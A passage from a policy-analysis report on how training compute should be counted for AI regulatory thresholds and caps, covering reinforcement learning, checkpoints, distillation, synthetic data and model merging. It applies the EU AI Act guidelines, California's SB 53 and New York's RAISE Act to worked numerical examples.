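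The balance between pretraining and post-training has since shifted again. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) concludes from OpenAI's loss figures that its progress from 2023 to late 2025 came almost entirely from post-training, apart from the larger GPT-4.5. But *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) finds that OpenAI's pretraining loss has fallen about seven times as fast since February 2026 as it did before. A cap that covered only pretraining would have missed most of OpenAI's work in the earlier period, but pretraining is now too important a part of that work to leave out.

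### What the later compute buys

Khatri and colleagues found that the gain from reinforcement learning follows an S-shaped curve:

gain = (A − R) / (1 + (M / C)^B)

Here R is the model's success rate at the start, A is the ceiling it approaches, C is the compute used for reinforcement learning, M is the compute that brings half the possible gain, and B sets how steep the curve is. With B at about 2, close to the paper's value for its best method, using M brings 50 percent of the possible gain, twice as much compute brings 80 percent, and four times as much brings 94 percent. The researchers fitted the curve to the first half of a run of 100,000 GPU-hours, and it predicted the second half well.

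However, letting the model write longer answers raised the ceiling, as did using a larger model. The larger model needed a sixth of the reinforcement learning compute to overtake the smaller one. A developer who has nearly exhausted the gains from reinforcement learning on one base model can therefore get more by improving the base model.

In *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training*, Shen, Li and colleagues (2026) studied how to divide compute between pretraining and reinforcement learning. They pretrained small models on human chess games, fine-tuned them on examples of reasoning and then used reinforcement learning on chess puzzles. When the total budget was small, spending nearly all of it on pretraining worked best, because extra reinforcement learning could not make up for weak pretraining. As the budget grew, the best share for reinforcement learning rose, from 5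 to 32 percent for a model with 20 million parameters. The percentages may not carry over from tiny chess models to large language models, but the shift toward reinforcement learning fits what the laboratories have done.

Researchers disagree about whether reinforcement learning gives a model new abilities or mainly makes it more reliable at things it could already sometimes do. In the chess experiments, it raised the chance that a single attempt would succeed, but for the larger models it hardly changed the chance that at least one of 16 attempts would succeed. On programming tasks, the Cursor team saw both improve. Toby Ord, a philosopher, argues that models trained this way need to generate much more text to solve harder problems, so part of the cost recurs with every use. Epoch AI replies that the cost of reaching any given level of ability falls quickly. Compute used to run a finished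 model does not enter its weight lineage, so a cap on training would not count it.

The same amount of reinforcement learning achieves more on a better base model. Cursor tested this by giving a smaller model three different amounts of continued pretraining, followed by fine-tuning and identical reinforcement learning. The versions with lower loss did better after the reinforcement learning. So although adding up the FLOP from each stage gives the total compute used, two models with the same total may differ a good deal in ability.

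### Pauses, restarts and shared bases

A checkpoint is a saved copy of the weights, usually with the other numbers the training program needs to continue. If the example model trains on half its 10^13 tokens in January and the other half in September, the total is still 6×10^24 FLOP, and the result should be essentially the same as without the break. The PNET could treat explosions more than five seconds apart as separate because distant instruments can usually distinguish them. But weights do not change while they sit on a disk, so the second half of the training depends on the first however long the pause lasts.

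Training also stops for ordinary reasons, such as broken hardware. The *Composer 2 Technical Report* describes how Cursor kept such interruptions from wasting work. Its system saved weights, partly finished rollouts and scored groups, so a restarted job could train on answers from before the failure. Engineers could replace the running code one process at a time, and training continued through failures in the services that generated rollouts. If a cap treated each uninterrupted job as a unit, the same model might count as one large unit if trained on reliable machines, but would count as dozens of small ones if the machines kept crashing.

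Even a single rollout may come from more than one version of the weights. Cursor sent updated weights to the machines while they were still generating rollouts, so the end of a rollout could come from a newer version than its beginning.

After a crash, a training program often has to repeat the steps since the last checkpoint, so the chips do more operations than the final weights reflect. An inspector who adds up chip time would count the lost steps, but one who traces the final weights back through their checkpoints would not.

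A lineage can also branch, because any number of developers can start from the same checkpoint. DeepSeek-V3, R1-Zero and R1 were all trained from one base model (*DeepSeek-R1*, 2025). Including the base, V3 took about 2.79 million GPU-hours and R1-Zero about 2.88 million. Adding these figures gives 5.67 million, but that counts the base twice, and DeepSeek used only about 2.89 million for both. A limit on a company's total compute should count the base once, but a limit on each model should count it in full for both, since both benefit from all of it. Epoch's database uses the per-model method, so a model's total includes any pretrained model it was built on, and a separate column records fine-tuning.

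Product names are a poor guide to these relationships. Cursor says it built Composer 2 and Composer 2.5 on the same Kimi K2.5 checkpoint, although the names suggest that the second continues from the first. Cursor did not name that base when it released Composer 2. Other people worked it out, and Moonshot then confirmed, in a statement quoted by Willison (2026), that Cursor had used its model under a commercial agreement.

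Conversely, a model with a new name may be mostly an old one. In a reply to backslashN, the LessWrong user Vladimir_Nesov guesses from the published loss curves that both OpenAI and Anthropic continue pretraining from earlier checkpoints. If so, some of their successive models could be checkpoints from a single pretraining run.

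## How compute reaches a model through other models

A weight lineage includes only the training that changed one set of weights. It leaves out compute used on other models, even though that compute can benefit the model through synthetic data, distillation and merging.

### Text written by another model

To make synthetic data, a developer collects prompts, such as math problems or programming tasks, and sends them to a strong model. It stores the answers, if possible with the reasoning behind them, and throws out the bad ones. It then fine-tunes its own model on the rest, just as it would on answers written by people. The developer doesn't need the strong model's weights, so anyone who can buy the answers can do this.

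Most of what people now call distillation works this way. Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?* argues that "synthetic data" is a better name for it, because distillation in the older technical sense means training a student model to match a teacher's probabilities.

A strong model can supply more than answers. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) describes rival companies using its model Claude to invent tasks for reinforcement learning and to grade answers against a list of criteria. The training data of a student model trained with those grades may contain no text written by Claude, so a rule about "training on outputs" might not cover it.

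DeepSeek's R1 is still one of the best-documented examples. In January 2025 the company fine-tuned several openly released Qwen and Llama models on 800,000 samples from R1, with no reinforcement learning, according to *DeepSeek-R1*. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) puts these samples at about 4 billion tokens in total and R1's own training at 4×10^24 FLOP. At 2P operations per token, R1 used about 3×10^20 FLOP to generate the samples. The table gives the fine-tuned models' test scores and the compute needed to train each on the samples once, at 6P operations per token. AIME and MATH are mathematics tests, and GPQA is a set of difficult science questions.

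| Model | Active parameters | One pass, FLOP | AIME | MATH | GPQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1 (teacher) | 37 billion | | 79.8% | 97.3% | 71.5% |
| Qwen student | 32 billion | 7.7×10^20 | 72.6% | 94.3% | 62.1% |
| Qwen student | 14 billion | 3.4×10^20 | 69.7% | 93.9% | 59.1% |
| Qwen student | 7 billion | 1.7×10^20 | 55.5% | 92.8% | 49.1% |
| Qwen student | 1.5 billion | 3.6×10^19 | 28.9% | 83.9% | 33.8% |

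One training pass for the 32-billion-parameter student used about a five-thousandth of R1's training compute, and the student came within ten points of R1 on all three tests. The Qwen models had already been pretrained, so R1's text does not account for all of their performance. But DeepSeek found that, for smaller models, learning from R1 worked better than reinforcement learning alone.

How much compute distillation saves depends heavily on the test. Epoch AI estimates that R1's students needed several times less pretraining compute to reach a given GPQA score, and orders of magnitude less for MATH. For a broad range of abilities, it thinks the evidence weakly supports a several-fold saving. One of its examples is Olmo 3, an open model that beat the best open models of its size on several tests using a sixth as many training tokens. Distillation was only part of how Olmo 3 was trained,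 so Epoch AI treats that reduction as an upper bound on distillation's contribution.

The choice of text matters too. OpenAI found that students trained on a model's exact reasoning did better than students trained on summaries of it, according to O'Shei's *OpenAI cuts reasoning trace leaks to block model distillation* (2026). Two students could therefore learn quite different amounts from the same teacher and the same number of tokens.

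### Matching a teacher's predictions

At each point in a text, a model gives every possible next token a probability. A teacher model might give "river" 60 percent, "stream" 30 percent and everything else the remaining 10. If the student trains only on the finished text, it learns just that the word was "river". Distillation in the older sense trains the student to match all the probabilities. This gives it more information per token, but requires running the teacher on every token the student trains on.

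Busbridge, Shidani and colleagues (2025), in *Distillation Scaling Laws*, divide the cost into three parts. With the usual approximations, their formula is

C = 6pd + 2Pd + 6PD

where p is the number of parameters in the student, d is the number of tokens it trains on, and P and D are the same quantities for the teacher. The three terms are the student's training, the teacher's forward passes on the student's text, and the teacher's own training.

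The researchers trained student and teacher models with 143 million to 12.6 billion parameters and fitted a formula that predicts the student's loss. If the teacher already exists, so that its training compute isn't counted, distillation works better than ordinary training up to an amount of student compute that rises with the student's size. Beyond that amount, ordinary training catches up.

If a developer has to train the teacher too, and uses it for only one student, a model of the student's size would always reach a lower loss by training directly on the data with the same total compute. Busbridge and colleagues point out that this should not be surprising, since otherwise a model could learn more from the data through a teacher than directly. Distillation saves compute only when the teacher has other uses, such as training more students or serving customers.

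The teacher's size and training data affected the student only through the teacher's loss. Two teachers with the same loss produced equally good students, even if one had taken several times as much compute to train. A better teacher could produce a worse student, because its predictions became too hard for the student to match. Some students ended up better than their teachers.

In on-policy distillation, a newer method, the student generates its own attempts at a task, as in reinforcement learning. The teacher then calculates the probability it would assign to each token, and training moves the student's probabilities toward the teacher's. The student therefore gets feedback on every token, whereas reinforcement learning usually gives one score to a whole attempt. *Distillation in 2026 (so far)* (2026) reports that Qwen3's developers got better results with this method than with reinforcement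 learning, using about a tenth of the GPU-hours. That figure presumably excludes the compute used to train the teacher.

Many developers now use this method to combine specialists. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) describes how DeepSeek made a separate expert for each field, such as mathematics or coding, by fine-tuning the base model and then applying reinforcement learning. A single student then learned from all the experts. The *Solar Open 2 Technical Report* (2026) describes using twelve specialists with 250 billion parameters each. Each prompt went to only one specialist, so grading the student's rollouts took the same compute as it would have with a single teacher. The *MiMo-V2-Flash Technical Report* (2026) found that the student matched or beat its strongest teacher in most fields.

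These teachers are usually the same size as the student, so the student is not a scaled-down copy of a larger model. It benefits from a dozen separate reinforcement learning runs, none of which updated its own weights.

### Weights from several models

A developer can simply start from another model's weights, as Cursor did with Kimi K2.5. This transfers everything the earlier model learned and takes no compute at all. Merging does something similar with several models at once. In a common method, the developer starts with specialists trained from the same base and calculates

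W = B + a(X − B) + b(Y − B)

where B is the base model's weights, X and Y are the weights of two specialists, and a and b set how much of each specialist's changes to keep. More specialists just add more terms. The developer tries a few values of a and b, tests the results and keeps the best.

Merging takes about three operations per weight for each specialist model. Merging twelve specialists with 100 billion weights each would take 3.6×10^12 FLOP, about as much as a model of that size uses to generate 18 tokens. Testing the merged model would take far more compute than the merge.

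The specialists' changes can interfere with one another, and researchers have developed variants of the method to reduce this. *Model Merging Scaling Laws in Large Language Models* (2025), a study of 10,866 models, found that larger models are easier to merge and that the choice of merging method matters less for them. *Strong Starts, Simple Recipes* (2026) cites a comparison in which merging recovered most of the gains from distilling several teachers into one student. If that holds for the largest models, developers can get most of the benefit of combining specialists with almost no compute.

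Developers can also combine merging with distillation. In *No Pain, More Gain* (2026), a student that started from the shared base had trouble learning medical and tool-use skills from its teachers. Starting from the teachers' merged weights helped a good deal and required no extra training, though the merge that scored best on its own did not produce the best student after distillation. *P$^2$-MOPD* (2026) adjusts the mixing proportions during distillation, along with the student's weights. A law with one rule for merging and another for training would have to apply both rules to the same job.

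### The ancestry graph and three ways to total it

All these relationships can be drawn as a graph in which each model is a node, with an arrow to it from every model that supplied its weights, training text or grades. A node's own compute is the compute its developer used to train it from its starting weights.

The smallest total counts only the node. A larger one adds the work that other models did specifically for it, by writing its training text or grading its rollouts. The largest also adds the compute of all its ancestors, each counted once even if several paths lead back to it. (Following only the arrows for weights gives the total for the weight lineage, which falls between the smallest and the largest.)

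Suppose a teacher model with a trillion parameters took 10^26 FLOP to train. A student model with 100 billion parameters starts from random weights and trains on 10^13 tokens, which takes 6×10^24 FLOP. In one version, the student then trains on another 100 billion tokens that the teacher generated. In the other, it trains to match the teacher's probabilities on all the original 10^13 tokens.

| Total, FLOP | Teacher writes 10^11 tokens | Teacher's probabilities for 10^13 tokens |
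|---|---|---|
| Student alone | 6.06×10^24 | 6×10^24 |
| Student and the teacher's work for it | 6.26×10^24 | 2.6×10^25 |
| All ancestors | 1.06×10^26 | 1.26×10^26 |

If only a student's own training counts, both students are within a limit of 10^25 FLOP, although each learned from a model trained with ten times that much compute. If the compute used to run the teacher for the student also counts, the total hardly changes for the student that trained on text, but the other student goes well over the limit, because running the large teacher on every token takes more than three times as much compute as training the student. If the compute used to train all ancestor models counts too, both students are at more than ten times the limit.

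Now suppose the developer uses the same teacher to write text for ten such students. If each student's total includes the compute used to train all its ancestors, each total is 1.06×10^26 FLOP, and the ten add up to 1.06×10^27. The chips actually performed 1.63×10^26 FLOP, because the teacher trained only once. As with DeepSeek's V3 and R1-Zero, adding the totals for separate models counts their shared training more than once.

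Specialists create the opposite problem. Suppose a developer starts with a base model trained on 6×10^24 FLOP and makes twelve specialists from it, each with another 3×10^24 FLOP of reinforcement learning. Each specialist has a lineage total of 9×10^24 FLOP, just below the limit. A student then starts from the base model and learns from all twelve specialists, using 10^11 tokens of its own rollouts. This adds about 10^23 FLOP, including the teachers' grading, so the student's lineage total is only 6.1×10^24 FLOP. The student has learned from 4.2×10^25 FLOP of training, more than four times the limit, although no model's lineage total exceeds it. Merging the twelve specialists would give a similar result, but the last step would take 3.6×10^12 FLOP instead of about 10^23.

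Sometimes a model's lineage already includes its teacher's training, so only the teacher's grading adds compute. *Distillation in 2026 (so far)* describes how the developers of GLM-5 used an earlier checkpoint of the same model to restore skills that later training had weakened. Cursor used Composer 2.5 as its own teacher by giving it a hint, then training it to behave the same way without the hint.

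### When the teacher belongs to someone else

A developer can easily find out how much compute its own teacher models used, but a teacher may also belong to a competitor that never agreed to its use. In 2026, several American companies accused Chinese companies of using their models as teachers without permission.

In February, Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of collecting over 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. It attributed more than 13 million to MiniMax, over 3.4 million to Moonshot and over 150,000 to DeepSeek. Anthropic also said that MiniMax moved nearly half its traffic to a new Claude model within 24 hours of its release. If so, a graph of the MiniMax model's ancestry would include two Claude models, and only MiniMax would know how much of its training data came from each.

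Anthropic calls distillation legitimate and widely used, and notes that developers routinely distill their own models into smaller ones. But it objects that competitors can use the method to gain another company's capabilities "at a fraction of the cost" of developing them.

OpenAI had already accused DeepSeek of trying to "free-ride" on American work, in a memo to Congress quoted in TechInformed's *Anthropic accuses Chinese AI labs of Claude distillation*. Anthropic later told two US senators that Alibaba had collected 28.8 million exchanges between April and June, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic claims that China's Alibaba illicitly distilled its models*. In September, OpenAI's *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign* described a campaign to extract hidden reasoning from the company's models. That month OpenAI also accused Moonshot of large-scale distillation, according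 to Ruberry (2026), *OpenAI accuses top Chinese lab of distilling models*.

People disagree about how much the accused companies gained from distillation. SecureWorld's *U.S. Agencies Call Out China's Industrial-Scale Distillation of Frontier AI Models* (2026) reports that the NSA, the FBI and the US cybersecurity agency called it the "critical core" of the Chinese companies' model development. The blog post *Distillation Aint What It Used To Be* (2026) argues that training on the outputs of leading models is useful, especially for getting a model started on reasoning, but is far from the main source of Chinese progress.

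Nathan Lambert, a researcher who writes about open models, agrees with the blog. In *How distillation is used today and what performance uplift it gives*, Lambert says that text from a strong model mostly helps at the start of post-training, particularly in a new field. The long process of filtering, further fine-tuning and reinforcement learning that follows now accounts for more of the final performance than it used to.

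The reported numbers are consistent with both views. Epoch AI estimates that MiniMax may have collected 100 billion tokens, about 25 times as many as were used to train the models distilled from R1. If its exchanges were the same length, DeepSeek would have collected only 1.5 billion tokens, which is unlikely to explain much of its progress. Epoch AI guesses that distillation narrows a tenfold gap in compute by several times but does not close it.

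A chain of models can pass through several owners. Thinking Machines, an American company, pretrained its model Inkling itself but began fine-tuning it with synthetic data from Kimi K2.5, according to Sequoia Capital's *America's Open-Model Paradox*. This was lawful because Moonshot had released Kimi K2.5 openly. If Moonshot trained Kimi K2.5 on Claude's outputs, then Claude is also an ancestor of Inkling and of Cursor's Composer models. Thinking Machines and Cursor could not find out how much compute was used to train Claude.

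### Should the teacher's compute count?

The best reason to count a teacher's compute is that anyone with access to a strong teacher could otherwise easily get around the cap. Teachers over the limit would still be available if they had been trained before the cap or in countries outside it. A developer could use one 10^26 teacher to train many students, each officially a small model. The twelve specialists are another reason, because their developer never trains a model above the limit but still benefits from more than four times as much compute.

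The results of Busbridge and colleagues strengthen this case. When the teacher's training counts in full, distilling a single student is never better than ordinary training with the same total, so a developer gains nothing by moving compute into a teacher. When it does not count, developers have a good reason to move it there. For a student with over 10 billion parameters and a total budget above 10^25 FLOP, the study's formula recommends dividing the compute about equally between training the student, running the teacher and training the teacher. An inspector who looked only at the student would find a third of it. (The formula is extrapolating here, since the experiments were much smaller, and it predicts pretraining loss, not the skills that specialists pass on.)

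The main objection is that a student rarely gets the full benefit of its teacher's compute. R1's 1.5-billion-parameter student would be assigned the same 4×10^24 FLOP as the 32-billion-parameter one, though it scores 29 percent on AIME and the larger student scores 73. A model trained on a single page of the teacher's writing would be assigned the same amount. The strongest model is also not always the best teacher. natolambert reports that open projects have struggled to improve their results by switching to stronger teachers, and that a smaller model often works best as the teacher.

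If a good teacher cut the compute a student needed to a fifth, the student in the table that trained on the teacher's text would perform like a model trained alone with about 3×10^25 FLOP. Counting only the student's own compute would give a fifth of that figure, and adding the compute of all its ancestors would give more than three times that figure. But any single multiplier would be a guess, because the saving varies so much between tests.

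Developers would also struggle to comply. Companies seldom publish the training compute of their closed models, and Epoch AI calls its own figure for OpenAI's o1, 4×10^25 FLOP, a speculative guess. Even the compute used to generate the student's training data is hard to calculate from outside, because a customer knows how many tokens it bought but not how many parameters the teacher used to produce them. Text from AI models is now common on the web, so almost any new pretraining run includes output from teachers that its developer never chose. A workable rule would need to ignore teachers that supply less than some minimum amount of data, which would give developers a reason to use several teachers and stay just under the minimum with each.

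Counting all ancestors would still leave out much of the compute behind a model. At the three companies that Epoch AI compared, final training runs used less than half of the research and development compute. Much of the rest went to experiments. The developer used what it learned from them, but their weights and outputs may never enter the final model. A company can also learn from a competitor's experiments, by reading published papers or hiring the people who ran them, and the graph would have no arrow for that.

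## What present AI laws add together

The European Union, California and New York each impose duties on developers once a model's training compute passes a threshold. The EU has the most detailed rule on which compute counts, set out in the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025). California's rule is one sentence, which New York has since copied.

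This example shows how much the texts differ. A developer pretrains a model with 6×10^25 FLOP and continues pretraining with another 10^25. It then uses 10^23 for fine-tuning and 2.5×10^25 for reinforcement learning, including the rollouts. Training the reward model that scores the rollouts takes another 10^24 FLOP. A larger teacher model, which took 2×10^26 FLOP to train, generates some of the training text. Generating this text takes 10^25 FLOP, and the developer keeps the text private.

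Training the model's own weights takes 9.51×10^25 FLOP. Adding the synthetic text brings the total to 1.051×10^26, and adding the reward model and the teacher brings it to 3.06×10^26.

### The European count

The AI Act's threshold for systemic risk, 10^25 FLOP, applies to "cumulative" training compute. According to a recital (an explanatory passage that precedes the articles), this includes activities meant to improve the model's capabilities before deployment, such as pretraining, synthetic data generation and fine-tuning. The Commission did not think it could list every such activity because methods change too fast. As a general rule, it expects providers to count all compute that contributes to the model's capabilities, in particular any that directly updates the weights.

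The compute used to generate synthetic data counts if the data is not publicly accessible, even for samples that the developer discards. If a developer generates 100 samples and trains on the best 10, it has to count the compute for all 100, because it needed all of them to find the best 10. The guidelines' annex on counting does not mention rollouts, but they are also text that a model generates for private training, so the same rule presumably covers them.

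Experiments in making synthetic data do not count if they fail and the developer discards the results. The guidelines treat such experiments as research that improves the model only through what people learn from it. Rejected samples do count, and it may be hard to tell them from failed experiments. A developer that generates ten equal batches and trains on one could call the other nine rejected samples or failed experiments. Its count for synthetic data would be ten times higher if it called them rejected samples.

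The compute used to generate public synthetic data does not count toward the total, because developers may be unable to distinguish that data from other public text. A developer near the threshold could lower its total by publishing its synthetic data before training on it. Competitors could then use the data too, which might discourage developers from doing so.

Providers also do not have to count evaluations, red-teaming (deliberate attempts to make a model misbehave), exploratory research, or the training of reward models and distillation teachers. Because evaluations and red-teaming are not counted, a developer near the threshold has no reason to do less of them. In the example, the European total is 1.051×10^26 FLOP, which includes everything except the training of the reward model and the teacher.

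The guidelines treat merging differently from distillation. If a developer merges several models or starts from existing weights, the compute used to train those weights counts. The twelve specialists described earlier, all made from one base model, have 4.2×10^25 FLOP of training among them. Merging them gives a European total of 4.2×10^25, well above the threshold. If the developer instead distills them into a student that starts from the same base, the total is about 6.1×10^24, well below it. The two methods can produce similar models, so a developer who can use either has a good reason to distill.

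The exception for teachers covers only their training. Running a teacher to produce private text clearly counts. Running it to supply probabilities for the student to match probably also counts under the general rule, though the guidelines don't address it directly. In the earlier example, a student was trained with 6×10^24 FLOP to match a trillion-parameter teacher, and running the teacher on all the student's training text took 2×10^25 FLOP. The student would be above the threshold only if the compute used to run the teacher counted.

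### Estimates and their margin of error

Providers can estimate training compute with the formula C = 6PD or, as Epoch AI often does, from the chips' running time, top speed and utilization. One of the Commission's examples is a model whose training took 370,000 chip-hours on Nvidia H100s. At a top speed of 989 trillion FLOP per second per chip and 50 percent utilization, that comes to about 6.5×10^23 FLOP.

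The two methods can disagree even when every input is correct. To save memory, many training programs discard intermediate results during the forward pass and recalculate them during the backward pass. The guidelines exclude this repeated work, but it still takes chip time. If a program repeats the whole forward pass, it performs about 8P operations per token instead of 6P, so a provider that starts from chip time has to subtract a quarter from its total.

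The estimate has to be accurate to within 30 percent, in the provider's best judgment. This margin does not matter for the example model, since its pretraining alone is six times the threshold. But if every stage were a tenth of the size, training the weights would have used 9.51×10^24 FLOP, just below the threshold, and generating the synthetic text would bring the total to 1.051×10^25, just above it. A provider could report as little as 8.1×10^24 for this smaller model and stay within the margin. Under a cap, the same margin would let some developers exceed the limit by up to 30 percent.

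Providers must make their first compute estimate before the large pretraining run begins. If they expect to pass 10^25 FLOP, they have two weeks from then to notify the Commission. Otherwise, they must keep monitoring their compute use. A cap would also need this kind of forecast.

The guidelines use a narrower count for smaller models. A model that can generate language, or images or video from text, is normally a "general-purpose" model if its training compute exceeds 10^23 FLOP. Only compute that directly updates the weights counts toward this threshold. A small model trained with 9×10^22 FLOP on synthetic text that took another 5×10^22 FLOP to generate would therefore fall below the threshold, though it would exceed it under the broader count.

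The counting rules do not seem to have changed in 2026. The European Commission's official download page for its *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025) lists only one publication date, 18 July 2025. Mayer Brown's *EU AI Act News* (2026) dates the guidelines to both 28 April and 18 July 2026, but the content it describes matches the 2025 text.

The threshold of 10^25 FLOP may itself change. In April, Bertuzzi's *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (2026) reported that experts and EU governments had urged an update and that tens of models would probably pass the threshold in the coming months. The Commission had not committed to a change, though LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026) lists a review of the threshold among the Commission's priorities for the year.

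The guidelines are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the AI Act authoritatively. But the Commission bases its enforcement on them, and since 2 August 2026 it has been able to fine providers up to 3 percent of their worldwide annual turnover or 15 million euros, whichever is higher. The AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models, sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*.

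### California's one sentence

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (SB 53), which the governor approved in September 2025, defines a frontier model as a foundation model (broadly, a general-purpose one) trained with more than 10^26 integer or floating-point operations. In the text reproduced by Counsel Stack, this total must include the original training run and "any subsequent fine-tuning, reinforcement learning, or other material modifications the developer applies" to an earlier foundation model.

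All the training of the example model's own weights fits this description. Continued pretraining is not on the list, but it is either part of the original run or a material modification. The total is therefore 9.51×10^25 operations, about 5 percent below the threshold. The definition does not mention synthetic data, reward models, teacher models or model merging. If the compute for the synthetic text counts, the total rises to 1.051×10^26 operations and the model is a frontier model.

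There are reasonable arguments for both readings. The words "shall include" suggest that the list is incomplete, and the developer did use the computing power to train this model. But everything on the list changes the model's weights, and generating text with another model does not. The narrower reading seems somewhat more natural, though developers cannot be sure a court would agree.

A similar question is whether generating rollouts counts. The sentence covers computing "for" reinforcement learning, which most naturally includes it. If the developer in the example trained on only a tenth of the tokens it generated, updating the weights would account for less than a quarter of the reinforcement learning compute by the earlier formula, or about 5.8×10^24. If only those updates counted, the model would be at 7.6×10^25, and even counting the synthetic text would not bring it over the threshold.

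Adding the reward model alone gives 9.61×10^25, which is still under the threshold. Adding the teacher's training would put the model far over it, but that would require a very broad reading of the sentence, since the developer did not apply that training to the student's weights or to any model they descend from.

Who trained the teacher also matters. If the developer did, the teacher's 2×10^26 operations already make it a "frontier developer", and the student's total determines only whether the student is another of its frontier models. If the developer rented the teacher from another company, the student's total may determine whether the law applies to the developer at all.

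### New York's short-lived distillation clause

New York's governor signed the RAISE Act in December 2025. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025), as it is formally titled, defined a frontier model as one that took more than 10^26 operations and over $100 million of compute to train. It also included any model produced by "knowledge distillation" from such a teacher model at a compute cost of more than $5 million.

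A sufficiently expensive student falls under the law because its teacher does. The law does not add the teacher's compute to the student's total, so nobody has to decide how much of it should count.

But the definition of distillation was fairly narrow. It covered supervised learning in which a larger model, or its output, trains a smaller one with "similar or equivalent capabilities". It would not cover developers that combine a dozen specialists of the student's own size. It probably would not cover a developer that used a strong model only to score rollouts, because reinforcement learning is not usually considered supervised. It also would not cover a small student that learned a good deal from its teacher but remained much weaker.

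The $5 million minimum also excluded cheap distillation. Assuming an H100 costs $2 an hour and runs at the Commission's 50 percent utilization, $5 million buys about 4.5×10^24 FLOP. Training R1's largest Qwen student for one pass over R1's samples took less than a five-thousandth of that. Only the cost of the final training run counted toward the minimum, at average US cloud prices when training began, so a developer that distilled by fine-tuning an existing model could probably stay below it.

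The $100 million test had a different weakness. As computing gets cheaper, a model could exceed the operations threshold but not the cost threshold. At the same utilization, 10^26 FLOP takes about 56 million H100-hours, which cost more than $100 million only if the price is above $1.78 an hour.

The December text did not specify which stages counted toward the 10^26 operations, so the example model's status under the first test was even less certain than in California. But the distillation clause would probably have covered the model if its capabilities were similar to the larger teacher's. The teacher's training would have cost over $100 million at any price above about 89 cents an hour.

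New York replaced this text in March 2026, before it took effect. Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) reports that the amendment removed both the cost test and the distillation clause. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* now uses the same counting sentence as California's law and takes effect on 1 January 2027. According to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*, the final law does not cover distilled models, though one whose own training takes more than 10^26 operations would still qualify.

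New York's legislature deleted a clause about teacher models, so a court would have little reason to count a teacher's compute toward the total. The deletion does not settle whether synthetic data counts. A new office in the state's Department of Financial Services can adopt rules to implement the law, and could perhaps use them to clarify this.

The table applies each text to the example.

| Compute | FLOP | EU guidelines | California, and New York as amended | New York as signed in December 2025 |
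|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining | 6×10^25 | Counts | Counts | Counts |
| Continued pretraining | 10^25 | Counts | Counts | Silent, probably counts |
| Fine-tuning | 10^23 | Counts | Counts | Silent, probably counts |
| Reinforcement learning | 2.5×10^25 | Counts | Counts | Silent, probably counts |
| Private synthetic text | 10^25 | Counts | Silent | Silent |
| Reward model's training | 10^24 | Does not count | Silent | Silent |
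| Teacher's training | 2×10^26 | Does not count | Silent, probably does not count | Separate distillation clause |
| Total | | 1.05×10^26 | 9.5×10^25, or 1.05×10^26 with the synthetic text | The same two totals |
| Threshold | | 10^25 | 10^26 | 10^26 and $100 million |
| Result | | Above | Below, unless the synthetic text counts | Probably covered as a distilled model |

### When later training belongs to the same model

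A counting rule also needs to specify how long the count continues. The European Commission found it hard to say where one model ends and another begins, because developers distill, merge and compress models. It therefore defines a model's "lifecycle" broadly. The lifecycle begins with the large pretraining run and includes all later development of the model by the provider, or by another company on the provider's behalf, whether before or after release.

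This rule has no time window. If the example's developer waited two years after release before starting reinforcement learning, the 2.5×10^25 FLOP would still belong to the same model. For training, this makes more sense than a window like the PNET's five seconds. The recital, however, refers to activities "prior to deployment", so a provider could argue that training after release should not count, although the guidelines tell providers to track compute throughout the lifecycle.

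Product names do not affect the count. If OpenAI and Anthropic continue pretraining from earlier checkpoints, as Vladimir_Nesov guesses, several of their successive products could be one model under this rule. That model's compute total would keep growing until the developer started again from random weights. This growth does little harm under the AI Act, because a model that has passed the threshold generally keeps the same duties however much compute is added. But a cap with this rule would eventually stop a developer from updating the model at all, even to make small corrections.

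The guidelines do not explain how to add up training that branches. Each of the twelve specialists has received 9×10^24 FLOP, which is below the threshold. But all twelve come from one pretraining run by one provider, so the lifecycle rule, read literally, makes them a single model with 4.2×10^25 FLOP. On the same reading, the student distilled from them would also be part of that model. The exception for teachers applies "whether or not the parent model coincides with the concerned model", so the specialists' training apparently does not count for the student. Yet the general rule is to count all compute that updates the model's weights, which would include the specialists' training if they and the student are the same model.

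California's sentence has no time limit either, since it covers "any subsequent" modification the developer applies. Its phrase "preceding foundation model" suggests adding up compute along one line of weights, back to the original run. On that reading, each specialist model would have its own total.

### When another company continues the training

The lifecycle rule applies only to the provider and those working for it. The European Commission treats an unrelated company that modifies the model as the provider of a new one if the change is large enough. The Commission's rough test is whether the modification used more than a third of the original model's training compute.

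The Commission chose a fraction because training a larger model on the same amount of new data takes more compute, so a fixed limit would be stricter for companies that modify large models. In 2025 the Commission acknowledged that few modifications would reach a third of the original model's compute, but it expected the number to grow. Cursor's Composer 2.5 used more than five times the original model's compute, far more than a third.

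If the modifier cannot be expected to know the original's compute and cannot estimate it, the test is instead a third of the relevant threshold. That is about 3.3×10^24 FLOP if the original poses systemic risk and 3.3×10^22 if it does not. Orrick's *Guidelines on the Scope of the Obligation for GPAI Models* (2025) reports that the Commission's working paper suggested a threshold of 10^22 FLOP for general-purpose models instead of 10^23, which would have made the second figure smaller.

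Whether a company becomes a provider can therefore depend on what it knows. Suppose an unrelated company carries out the example's reinforcement learning after the original developer has used the synthetic text. The original total is 8.01×10^25 FLOP, and a third of that is 2.67×10^25. The second company uses 2.5×10^25, just below that limit, so it does not become a provider. If it doesn't know the original total and can't estimate it, the substitute limit applies, and the company becomes a provider because the same work uses more than seven times that limit. The treatment of the synthetic text also matters, because without it the original total would be 7.01×10^25 and a third would be 2.34×10^25, which the second company's work would exceed.

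A company that becomes the provider of a modified systemic-risk model takes on all the duties for such models, including notification. It needs to describe only its own changes in its technical documentation.

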